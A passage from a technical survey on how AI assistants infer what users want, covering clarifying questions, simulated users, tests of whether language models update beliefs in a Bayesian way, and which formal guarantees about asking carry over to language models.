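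Milli and Dragan tested this on data from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, giving eight possible reward functions. One group played only for their own points. The second group, the teachers, also earned the points of a learner who would see their moves. The literal robot identified the right reward function more often than the pragmatic robot in both groups, although the difference was not significant for the teachers. Some teachers may not have taught much, since the literal model fitted 30% of them better. But in simulations, this variation was not enough to make the pragmatic robot worse than the literal one, so people must have differed from the model in other ways too.

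A more accurate model of the teachers' behaviour didn't improve the robot's guesses. Milli and Dragan proved that one user model can predict people's actions better than another and still lead to worse conclusions about what they want. This matters for methods that use a language model as the user model, because predicting well what people write doesn't guarantee good inferences about their objectives.

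### What "the JetBlue flight" reveals

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied requests that are partly instructions and partly descriptions of a preference. A user says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight", naming an airline, and that flight happens to be expensive. An assistant that learned only from the choice of flight might conclude that the user likes expensive flights. But the user mentioned the airline and not the price, which suggests that the airline matters more. Their user model mixes two reasons for saying a sentence u when the available flights are M:

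$$P(u \mid \theta, M) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1 - \alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

The first term is high if the sentence is a good way to get the best available flight. The second is high if the sentence describes the user's preferences in general, whatever flights are on offer.

Crowdworkers played 813 games in pairs, with one as the user and the other as the assistant. The user had secret weights on eight features of flights. In each of six rounds, both players saw three new flights, and the assistant could pick one or ask for another description. The researchers tested how often a model given the user's sentences picked the best of three unseen flights, which random guessing would do a third of the time.

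| What the model learns from | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The flight the user asked for | 52.8% |
| The description in the sentence | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Exact knowledge of three of the eight weights | 60.2% |

Most of the advantage over learning from the flight alone came from reading the sentence as a description. The flights contributed more in later rounds, because users kept mentioning the same few features while each new flight gave evidence about all eight. Some requests remained ambiguous. A user who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue or may just be identifying a flight. A model that always used the better of the two readings would have reached 62.9%.

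These figures probably overstate the method's performance, because Lin and colleagues tested it on the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. The researchers had also assigned the preferences that the users described, so the users knew their objectives exactly.

### Users who are still finding out

Real users may not know what they like until they have tried it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this case. A *multi-armed bandit* is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. The player chooses among several arms that give random rewards, without knowing which arm has the highest average reward. In the assistive version, the user suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and the user sees the reward. The robot sees only the suggestions.

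The main result is that a robot can help such a user under a weak condition. If the user suggests the arm with the best record so far more often than any other arm, some robot policy makes the average loss per round shrink to zero. The policy in the proof keeps returning to every arm, at longer and longer intervals, so that the user learns what each is worth. The rest of the time, it pulls the arm the user has suggested most often.

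A robot that skips this exploration because it assumes the user already knows the best arm can fail permanently. Suppose a reader tries one article about tennis technique, finds it dull and asks for match reports from then on. If the robot always supplies the kind of article the reader has requested most, the reader may never discover that most articles on technique are better than the first. Chan and colleagues proved that a user and robot like these can settle permanently on the wrong arm.

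Users who learn badly on their own can be easy to help. One simulated user stayed with an arm after a win and switched after a loss. This is a poor strategy alone, but the robot can tell from each of the user's suggestions whether the last pull won, so it can choose as well as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four arms and 50 pulls, this user lost 3.5 wins on average with the robot's help, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy. The loss doubled when the robot assumed the user already knew the best arm. Help based on that assumption was worse than no help for four of the five kinds of simulated learner.

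The learners were all simple programs, so the numbers don't transfer to people. But the results suggest that an assistant should sometimes offer a sample before it asks a question. In a version where the robot could pull an arm or let the user pull one, it learned to try the arms first, then watch what the user chose, and then act on what it had learned.

### Preferences that depend on the question

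In the assistive bandit, each arm has a value before anyone tries it, but some human preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. Psychologists call these preferences *constructed*. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971 that many people prefer a bet that is likely to pay a small amount to one that occasionally pays a large amount, yet put a higher price on the second bet. A robot that asked "Which do you prefer?" would therefore learn the opposite ranking from one that asked "How much is each worth to you?" The logistic formula gives each bet a single reward, so for any θ it has to treat at least one of these answers as an error.

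The wording of a question can also change the answer. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, 72% of participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people to a gamble with the same average outcome. When the same programme was described by saying that 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

An assistant can correct for the wording of a question if the user has a settled preference and the assistant knows how strongly the wording affects answers. In the original flight example, the user wants the cheapest flight with probability 0.6 and the earliest with probability 0.4. Suppose the assistant asks, "You want the cheapest flight, don't you?" and the users who say yes are everyone who wants the cheapest flight and 30% of those who want the earliest. A "yes" then raises the probability of the cheapest flight to 0.6/0.72, or about 0.83, rather than 1. The question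 is worth 1.8, compared with 3 for a neutral question that users answer truthfully. But if the question created the preference, there is no earlier one to recover, and the theory provides no way to decide which wording was right.

### Questions that users can't answer

Users may have a clear objective but not know the answer to the assistant's question. If a user knows the answer with probability k, regardless of their objective, and otherwise says "I don't know", the question is worth k times what it would be if the user always knew. For example, when k is 0.37, the value of the neutral flight question falls from 3 to 1.1.

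Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing information matters in software engineering and which questions users can answer. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 reports of real software problems to leave out some information. A coding agent solved 23.7% of the problems on a sample of 700 rewritten reports, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

The researchers estimated how much each kind of information mattered using Shapley values, which average one factor's contribution over different combinations of the others. Information about the error, such as the message the program printed when it crashed, had the highest value, 0.183. The next highest value they discuss was 0.098, for details of how to implement the fix, while a description of the expected behaviour had 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so the order is only suggestive. The researchers also argue that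 people most often leave out information that matters less, but they give conflicting figures for how often error information is missing from vague reports, 65% in one place and 33% in another.

A question counted as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. "Share the stack trace" is typically answerable, because users can copy it from the screen. Most users can't answer "What is the middleware execution order?" because they can't observe the inside of the program. The researchers then trained a small model, Clariti, with rewards for asking answerable questions about important information and for avoiding repetition. The table shows results for 250 shortened reports.

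| Who asks | Questions per report | Answerable | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 34% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| Clariti | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| Clariti without the answerability reward | 2.5 | 34% | 24.4% |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

Clariti matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. Its questions were no more answerable than GPT-5's, but more of them were about the error (26% versus 10%). The result without the answerability reward was poor, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute to useless questions cluttering the agent's context. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano asked twice as many questions, with the same share answerable, and solved more problems.

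The full report is also an imperfect measure of what a user knows. A real user could run a command to find an answer that's missing from the report, or could have forgotten a detail the report includes.

### Users played by language models

In this experiment, GPT-5 played the user and could draw on the full report to answer. Most results on clarifying questions from language models depend on simulated users like this one. In the main tests of REVOIR, the simulated user's prompt contained the ambiguous question, its exact intended meaning and some background. It had to answer in one sentence, using only the background, and call any question the background couldn't answer irrelevant. It had to correct wrong answers when it could, without revealing the right one. A simulated user like this is given a fixed objective and processes every message, so by design it meets assumptions that real users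 may violate.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran tests with the smallest model in which they raised the share of questions their inattentive simulated user brushed off from a fifth to as much as 90%. REVOIR and its information-gain variant stayed accurate, while the ReAct methods became visibly worse. This is a fairly mild test, because a brush-off gives the assistant no information but doesn't mislead it. A user who misreads the question and confidently gives the wrong answer would do more damage.

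In the same paper, human annotators were more lenient than the simulated user, but there were only nine of them, all from the researchers' university. In six cases, they accepted an answer that contradicted what they were supposed to have meant, so some of their leniency may come from overlooking errors. The comparison also didn't test whether people would have answered the clarifying questions as the simulated user did.

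Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a much larger comparison. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The customer-service agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with people. The table compares people's messages with those of one simulated user, GPT-4o.

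| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers identified these features by matching words and patterns, so the figures are approximate. Simulated users also tended to give details before the agent asked for them. A typical one might open with a full name, email address and order number, where a person would write that they need help with a return. If the user volunteers everything, an assistant has less reason to ask, and tests will understate the value of clarifying questions. But a user who patiently answers every question makes asking look more useful than it is. It's therefore hard to tell whether testing with simulated users overstates or understates the value of asking.

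A better language model isn't necessarily a better simulated user. An index from 0 to 100 measures how closely simulated users match people in behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and GPT-5.1 scored 73.5. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to make the model behave more like the people in the study, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

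*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on shopping tasks from the same benchmark. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users overstated the agent's success rate on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

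Even the 451 people in the larger study were role-playing, with goals the researchers had given them. In the GATE and OPEN studies, people answered questions about their own tastes, but the assistants were older versions of GPT-4.

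## Does a language model's implicit belief about the user behave like a Bayesian one?

A clarifying question helps only if the assistant draws the right conclusion from the answer. In BED-LLM and REVOIR, a program outside the language model does part of this work by keeping a list of hypotheses and reweighting or removing them. An ordinary chatbot has no such list, so any belief it has about the user shows only in how its replies change during the conversation. Researchers have tested whether such changes follow Bayes' rule, but most of their experiments are about coins, animals or proteins, and few are about what a user wants.

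### A belief that nobody wrote down

A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability is called *in-context learning*, and in 2021 Xie and colleagues proposed that it is a form of Bayesian inference. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Drift to Coherence*, the idea is that the model infers a hidden concept θ that summarises the examples, and then makes predictions that fit this concept. After the text x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the next piece of text would be

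$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = \sum_\theta p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n},\theta)\;p(\theta\mid x_{1:n})$$

The last factor is a posterior over concepts. For a model that reads a conversation, θ would include the user's objective and whatever else shapes the text, such as topic and tone. Suppose the user who wants to fly to Boston on Friday adds that a recital starts at six. The model should then favor early flights, by an amount that depends on how much more often people who need to arrive early make such remarks than other people do. Training could produce such a belief even though nobody gave the network a list of objectives or a rule for updating its belief about them, because a network that keeps track of what a writer wants can better predict the rest of the text.

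One can test this proposal without looking inside the network, because a Bayesian model's probabilities must be consistent with each other in certain ways, whatever its prior and user model are.

### Predictions that must not drift

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one such requirement. It applies to *exchangeable* data, meaning observations whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of the same coin. After the observations z₁ to zₙ, the *martingale property* requires that

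$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n}) \quad\text{for every } k \ge 1$$

The prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for any later one, even though the model has to fill in the observations between them with its own predictions. A Bayesian who treats the observations as independent given θ meets this condition, because both predictions equal the sum of p(z | θ) p(θ | z₁, …, zₙ) over all θ, which doesn't depend on how far ahead the observation is.

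Suppose a traveller chose the cheapest flight in five of eight bookings. A Bayesian who initially considered every rate of choosing the cheapest flight equally likely now predicts that choice with probability 6/10, or 0.6. If this Bayesian imagines that the ninth booking is the cheapest flight, the prediction for the tenth rises to 7/11, or 0.636. If the imagined booking is some other flight, it falls to 6/11, or 0.545. The average is 0.6 × 0.636 + 0.4 × 0.545 = 0.6, so imagining a booking does not change the prediction on average.

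A model that went to 0.75 and 0.55 instead would average 0.67, so it would have become more confident that the traveller likes cheap flights just by reading its own guesses. Falck and colleagues call this an *introspective hallucination*. The proof that a free answer can't hurt on average uses the same requirement, applied to the belief about θ, so the guarantee doesn't hold for a model that violates it.

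Falck and colleagues had models read a data set and then continue it many times over. They checked three things:

- The average of the generated values should stay level along the continuation.
- A generated value should be as closely related to a distant successor as to its immediate one.
- Estimates of the coin's bias from different continuations should agree more closely when the model has read more data, because a Bayesian becomes more certain as evidence accumulates.

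A standard Bayesian model went through the same procedure, to show how much variation comes from chance alone.

Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed the first two checks when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures were more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Falck and colleagues also tried a version in words, with 80 invented patients who did or didn't have a symptom and a disease, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed it. On the third check, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. GPT-4 did worse on the coin tosses than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3, possibly because the two newer models had extra training to follow instructions.

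These results rule out exact Bayesian inference in the models of 2024, but they are weaker evidence of how far the models were from it. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 tosses. Falck and colleagues kept the continuations short for this reason.

The test also doesn't apply directly to a conversation, because conversations aren't exchangeable. "The cheapest, please" followed by "no, the earliest" means something different from the same two messages in reverse, so a Bayesian reader may end up with different beliefs when the order changes. But the reader's posterior, averaged over the replies it expects, must still equal its prior.

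### What changes with size, order and repetition

A 2025 experiment came closer to the way people talk about themselves. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used sentences such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen" and measured how their probability changed after a remark such as "I prefer reading social observers". For two candidate authors c₁ and c₂ and a remark x, Bayes' rule requires that

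$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

The left side is how far the model's odds moved, and the right side is how far they should have moved, given how likely the model thinks a fan of each author is to make the remark. Imran and colleagues computed both sides for 6,460 combinations and called the correlation between them the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*. It was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. Across the models, the coefficient correlated strongly with the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906).

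The updates were too small, which is compatible with a high correlation. In the models for which the paper lists figures, the observed updates grew only 0.30 to 0.48 times as fast as the required ones. If answers in the flight example are right nine times out of ten, the answer "cheapest" should multiply the odds by 9 and raise the probability of the cheapest flight from 0.6 to 0.93. A model that moved 0.48 times as far on the logarithmic scale would multiply the odds by only 2.9 and arrive at 0.81. It would still book the right flight, but it might ask an unnecessary second question. Imran and colleagues don't know why the updates were too small, and they tested only models that hadn't been trained as chatbots.

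Other experiments found different errors, so no single correction, such as doubling every update, would make language models Bayesian. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models shown the results of coin tosses broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the remaining error came from bad priors. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models searching for good biochemical designs overreacted to the first batch of data, which largely erased their prior knowledge, and then updated more sensibly. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), models reached different final beliefs about an unknown function when the same data arrived in a different order, while a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model for this problem, always reached the same beliefs.

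Kim and colleagues applied the martingale test to ordinary quiz questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Because each question had only a few possible answers, they could read the probabilities directly from the network. On average, these probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The early drift largely disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently. Fine-tuning the model with a penalty for drift also reduced it.

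An average that stays level is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it, as they point out. A model could keep its average level just by repeating its earlier answers in the same proportions, without learning anything from anyone else.

### When breaking Bayes' rule helps

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a language model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation with the model's own probabilities. Chen and colleagues conclude that those probabilities do not describe the world accurately.

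This can happen when a user repeats an answer only to seem consistent. If the user model treats the two answers as independent, Bayes' rule makes the assistant too confident. An assistant that discounts repeated answers breaks Bayes' rule under that user model but ends up closer to the truth. The small updates that Imran and colleagues measured might sometimes help for the same reason. Whether a model obeys Bayes' rule is therefore a separate question from whether it understands its user.

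### Models that do the calculation in writing

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer immediately. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested several newer models with and without *reasoning*, the long written deliberation that many models now produce before answering.

Filbry and colleagues first checked whether a model's probabilities obey the basic rules of probability. Suppose a model gives 60% to "the user wants the cheapest flight" and 50% to "the user wants the earliest", when only one can be true. Someone betting at those probabilities would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns at most 1. Bets that guarantee a loss are called a *Dutch book*. The researchers looked for Dutch books in models' answers to 30 sets of forecasting questions about politics, business and other events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they found Dutch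 books in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked all the questions of a set in the same chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

So the models can apply the rules of probability to numbers already in their context, but they don't seem to have one stable set of beliefs across separate prompts. This is a practical problem for any assistant that obtains each probability from a separate prompt, because the probabilities it combines may be inconsistent with each other.

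The next tests examined how the model updated its beliefs. In 20 Questions, the model had to identify a secret animal, which could be any animal. Filbry and colleagues compared its updates with the updates implied by its own answer probabilities. In a game they call ProteinWorld, the model had to identify one of eight invented protein classes from up to six experiments. The prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed to interpret the results, so a program could calculate the correct posterior.

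| Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Large errors after a few questions | Much better; best model mostly consistent for up to 10 questions | – |
| Proteins, posterior has a formula | Large errors after a few experiments | Almost exact | – |
| Proteins, posterior needs a simulation | – | Large errors | Almost exact |

Without reasoning, every model ended up assigning the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the one assigned by a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or experiments. The newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it far too much or too little probability. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program on the easier proteins. Models that reasoned set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors.

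Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that the harder proteins required a simulation, but it had no way to run one and made up the output. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program. They also found that modern reasoning models may no longer need a procedure like BED-LLM's, because models that updated their own beliefs did about as well without one.

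These networks succeeded only when they reasoned, so the Bayesian part is the calculation they write down, not their implicit belief. While writing out the calculation, a reasoning model makes its implicit hypothesis space explicit. In the protein game, the prompt also supplied the equivalent of a user model, which no real conversation does. A model that applies Bayes' rule perfectly could still be wrong about how often someone who says "cheapest" would prefer a direct flight.

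An assistant also has to choose what evidence to collect. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) found that extended reasoning made models better at interpreting evidence but did little to improve which evidence they chose to collect. This fits REVOIR's tests, in which models that reasoned for longer gave better answers but didn't ask more questions.

### Training a network to update

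Reasoning is slow. In the protein game, models typically wrote thousands of words rechecking a posterior that was already correct. An assistant would be faster if its network could update well in a single pass, and training on the behaviour of a Bayesian program can partly teach it to do this.

Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recommend flights. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, by Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), studies these models in a test about user preferences. A simulated user has fixed weights on departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each weight has one of five values, so there are at most 625 possible users. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers.

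Two versions of Gemma 2 9B were trained on the same task, one to copy the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly and the other to name the flight the user really preferred. On new users, the first agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to the 33% expected from guessing. This measure favours the first model because it was trained on the program's recommendations. But training on the right answers may also work less well because nobody could know in the early rounds which flight the user prefers, so the model has to learn to guess, whereas the Bayesian program recommends only what the evidence supports. STaR-GATE found a similar problem when its model trained on ideal replies and began to make things up.

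Both trained models passed some tests of Bayesian behaviour. Changing the order of the first four rounds made no significant difference, and neither did replacing one of the user's choices with a random one. Replacing three made both models less accurate. When the model trained on the Bayesian program disagreed with that program, it usually favoured the program's second choice. On average it gave that flight a probability of 52% and the program's last choice 17%. The other model's averages were 48% and 26%.

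Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for the beliefs inside the networks using *linear probes*, simple formulas trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered an approximate belief about the user's weights from the middle layers of both trained models, more accurately from the one that had copied the Bayesian program. They recovered almost nothing from the original model.

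To test whether the network uses this belief, the researchers overwrote part of its activity with a pattern typical of a particular kind of user, such as one who strongly prefers low prices. A Bayesian assistant would sometimes change its recommendation as a result and sometimes keep it. The model trained on the Bayesian program correctly changed or kept its recommendation 77% of the time, with the two cases weighted equally. The other model was correct 52% of the time, which is about chance level.

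They also fed the decoded beliefs into the Bayesian program's formula for choosing a flight. For the model that had copied the program, agreement rose only from 84% to 86%, so it already used its beliefs almost fully, and its remaining errors came mostly from the beliefs themselves. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had information about the user that it didn't use in its recommendations.

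### Training a network to ask as well

In the flight task, the assistant doesn't choose what to find out. Li, Chang and Garcia's small model, Llama 3.1 8B, also had to learn to choose its questions, by imitating a program that picks each one for its information gain. Its tasks were recommending films, decoding hidden circuits and guessing secret words.

Each circuit puzzle hides 24 bits, and the player may ask about 18 of them. The rest follow from the rules for building the circuits. Before training, the model never solved a puzzle completely. Afterwards it solved 93%, compared with 100% for the program. In the word game, which has a 40-word vocabulary, training cut the average number of guesses from 32 to 3.4.

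Li, Chang and Garcia compared students that imitated only the program's actions with students that also wrote down the program's belief at every turn. Writing down the belief made almost no difference for the circuits, because the answers to the questions are most of the solution. In the word game, the student without a written belief needed 19.2 guesses. Within three guesses it had usually collected enough information to identify the word, but it then lost track of what it had ruled out.

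The written belief introduced a new weakness. In about 2% of word games, the student mistakenly dropped the secret word from its list of candidates and then repeated the same wrong guess until the game ended. The program it had learned from never makes this mistake, so the training data contained no examples of recovering from it. An assistant that dropped the user's real objective from its notes could get stuck in the same way.

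The skill didn't transfer to new tasks. Li, Chang and Garcia trained a student on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, in all three combinations. No student did noticeably better than the untrained model, and one did worse. The students learned how to play each game rather than a general method of reducing uncertainty. According to the same paper, Qiu and colleagues did find that their training carried over to other kinds of recommendation and to shopping. The results may differ because choosing a hotel is much more like choosing a flight than guessing a word is like decoding a circuit. Learning how to ask may also transfer less easily than learning how to interpret choices. Neither experiment separates these explanations.

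### Holding a belief and acting on it

A correct belief about the user helps only if the assistant acts on it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied whether language models act on their beliefs in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three games: a simple contest played over many rounds against the same opponent, a version of poker, and a word game in which one player secretly doesn't know the word. The hidden facts were an opponent's strategy, card or role, rather than anyone's preferences.

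In four of five comparisons, linear probes recovered the hidden facts from the models' activations more accurately than the models stated them when asked. The beliefs recovered this way became less Bayesian as the games went on. The correlation between the models' updates and those Bayes' rule requires fell by more than half by round 10 of the simple contest and by turn 3 of the other two games. The updates also became too small, so the models gave new evidence too little weight late in a game. An assistant with the same weakness would give too little weight to a correction at the end of a long conversation.

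In the simple contest, Sobotka and colleagues calculated that each model would have earned more in about 95% of games if it had chosen the best reply to its own decoded belief. Llama's actual play was only 34% of the way from random to optimal.

A probe can find information in a network that the network does not treat as a belief. This is of some concern here, because the opponent's strategy is little more than how often each move has occurred, and a simple formula applied to the text of the prompt predicts it almost as well as the probe does. But the models also failed to make the best reply to the beliefs they stated in words. The prompt told them to answer with a single letter and nothing else, so they could not reason in writing first. The gap between beliefs and moves may be much smaller in models that can.

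Adding the decoded beliefs to the prompt changed the models' moves considerably but didn't reliably increase what they earned. So a failure to access those beliefs doesn't fully explain the models' trouble.

Results in other fields are mixed. In the biochemical experiments, reasoning models' stated beliefs agreed well with the designs they selected. But *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that models' stated probabilities in medical diagnosis left out information relevant to their decisions. The paper distinguishes this problem from incoherence, since an agent can act faithfully on incoherent probabilities. Similarly, in Su and Cardie's tests of clarifying questions, models recognised most ambiguous questions when asked to judge them but hardly ever asked for clarification.

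### Beliefs about users and beliefs about other things

Only a few of these experiments concern what a person wants.

| Study | What the belief is about | A user's preferences? |
|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | Coins, random numbers, invented patients | No |
| Gupta and colleagues | Coins | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Answers to quiz questions | No |
| Filbry and colleagues | Animals, invented proteins, future events | No |
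| Sobotka and colleagues | Opponents in games | No |
| Imran and colleagues | A speaker's favourite author, among other things | In part, from invented sentences |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Weights on four features of flights | Yes, simulated |
| Li, Chang and Garcia | Circuits, secret words, weights on eight features of films | For the films, simulated |

In the flight and film tasks, the user's objective is a short list of weights, as in active reward learning, and the evidence consists of choices between options, so a correct posterior can be computed. Imran and colleagues used evidence in ordinary words, but they could compare each model only with its own probabilities, and the speakers were imaginary.

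Nobody can calculate the correct posterior after the remark about the recital at six, because nobody knows how often travellers with each possible objective would say it. But one can still test whether the assistant's probabilities are consistent. If it gives the cheapest flight a probability of 0.6 before it asks a question, one can have it generate possible replies from the user, record its new probability after each, and check whether the average is still 0.6. These probabilities are hard to obtain. Filbry and colleagues found that a model's answers often conflict when they come from separate chats. Within a single chat, the earlier figure is in the model's context, and the model may adjust the new ones to match.

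## Which formal guarantees carry over to language models?

An assistant whose probabilities passed this consistency test would still satisfy only one premise of one theorem. Each guarantee has several premises, and whether they hold depends on how developers use the language model. A *plain* model reads the conversation and replies. A model *trained to ask*, as in STaR-GATE, has learned from conversations in which good questions led to better results. Developers can also put a model inside a *wrapper*, a program such as BED-LLM or REVOIR that keeps a list of hypotheses about the user and uses a formula to choose the next step.

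| Guarantee | Main premises | Plain model | Model trained to ask | Model in a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free question never lowers expected reward | Bayesian updates; the old best action stays available; the assistant finds the best action | Updates often break Bayes' rule | Updates improve on the training tasks, with no proof for others | Holds if the program applies Bayes' rule exactly and searches well |
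| Greedy questions are near-optimal | Fixed hypotheses; diminishing returns; a search of all questions | Nothing scores the questions | Training replaces the search | The program searches a few generated questions |
| Beliefs converge on the true objective | The objective has a positive prior; the user model is right; answers tell objectives apart | Nobody can list what has a positive prior | As for a plain model | Fails if the objective never enters the list |
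| An uncertain assistant defers to the user | Correct belief and reward function; rational user; one round; free feedback | Any deference comes from training | As for a plain model | Holds only as far as the estimated rewards are right |
| The joint policy is optimal | Small known sets of objectives and actions; the user plays a matching policy | Fails | Fails | Fails; a good response to a simulated user is the most it can offer |

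If a premise fails, an assistant may still behave well, but the theorem is no longer a reason to expect it.

### A free question, judged by the assistant's own beliefs

*The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) states the classical theorem about free answers in terms of *subjective* expected utility, which the assistant calculates from its own probabilities. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the user will be better off, because that also depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

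The paper extends the result to uncertain evidence, which it represents by likelihood ratios. This is useful for replies in ordinary language. If a user answers "nothing too pricey, I suppose", the assistant may not know which listed answer this matches, but it can still judge that the reply is three times as likely from someone who wants the cheapest flight as from someone who doesn't.

The evidence on Bayesian updating casts doubt on the first premise for plain models. Training a model to ask questions doesn't automatically make the premise hold, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model became less accurate when it asked for clarification of clear questions.

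A guarantee's premises are easier to inspect when it applies to a wrapper around a language model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove two propositions about REVOIR, both for the version in which the assistant's answer ends the conversation. They assume that a question changes only what the assistant knows. The assumption fails if, for example, the last cheap seat sells while the assistant waits for a reply.

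Proposition A.1 covers an assistant that picks from the same finite set X of actions before and after the question. Let r(x, b) be the expected reward of action x under belief b, minus the burden of any message. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_a\Big[\max_{x \in X} r(x, b'_a)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{x \in X} r(x, b)$$

This is the theorem about free answers again, which requires Bayesian updates and requires each reply to occur as often as the assistant predicts. But REVOIR drafts a new answer after each reply instead of choosing from a fixed set, and the new draft could be worse than the old one.

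Proposition A.2 deals with this case. Suppose that after practically every reply, each of K independent drafts has a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best possible reward. Let D be the width of the range in which all rewards lie. The probability that all K drafts miss is then at most δ^K, and a miss loses at most D, so

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[R_K(b'_a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_a\big[R^*(b'_a)\big] - \varepsilon - (D - \varepsilon)\,\delta^K$$

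where R_K is the reward of the best of the K drafts and R* is the best reward that any action could bring. Asking beats acting at once if the question raises the best achievable reward by more than ε + (D − ε)δ^K.

In the flight example, rewards range from 0 to 10, and a question that users answer truthfully raises the best achievable reward by 3. With ε = 0, an assistant that drafts a single booking must pick the right flight more than 70% of the time after either reply. With five drafts, each needs only a 22% chance of being right, provided the assistant can tell which draft is best. If users answer correctly only 80% of the time, the question raises the best achievable reward by only 1, and a single draft must be right more than 90% of the time.

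REVOIR generated one draft per reply in the question-answering tests, so its guarantee there depends on the model nearly always writing a good answer when given the intent. More drafts wouldn't help if the model always mishandles one kind of reply, because δ would be 1 for that kind.

REVOIR's belief updates are a further weak point. The language model rates all the hypotheses again each turn, and the new weights, averaged over the possible replies, need not equal the old ones. Suppose the model rates the 1947 film at 10 and the 1994 remake at 5, which gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33. It considers a question that users with either intent would answer with "the famous one". This reply carries no information, so the weights should not change. If the model instead rates the films at 10 and 2 after reading it, the weight of the 1947 film rises to 0.83. An answer that names only Edmund Gwenn now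 looks 0.17 better than before, so the useless question seems worth asking.

### A user who needs a refundable ticket

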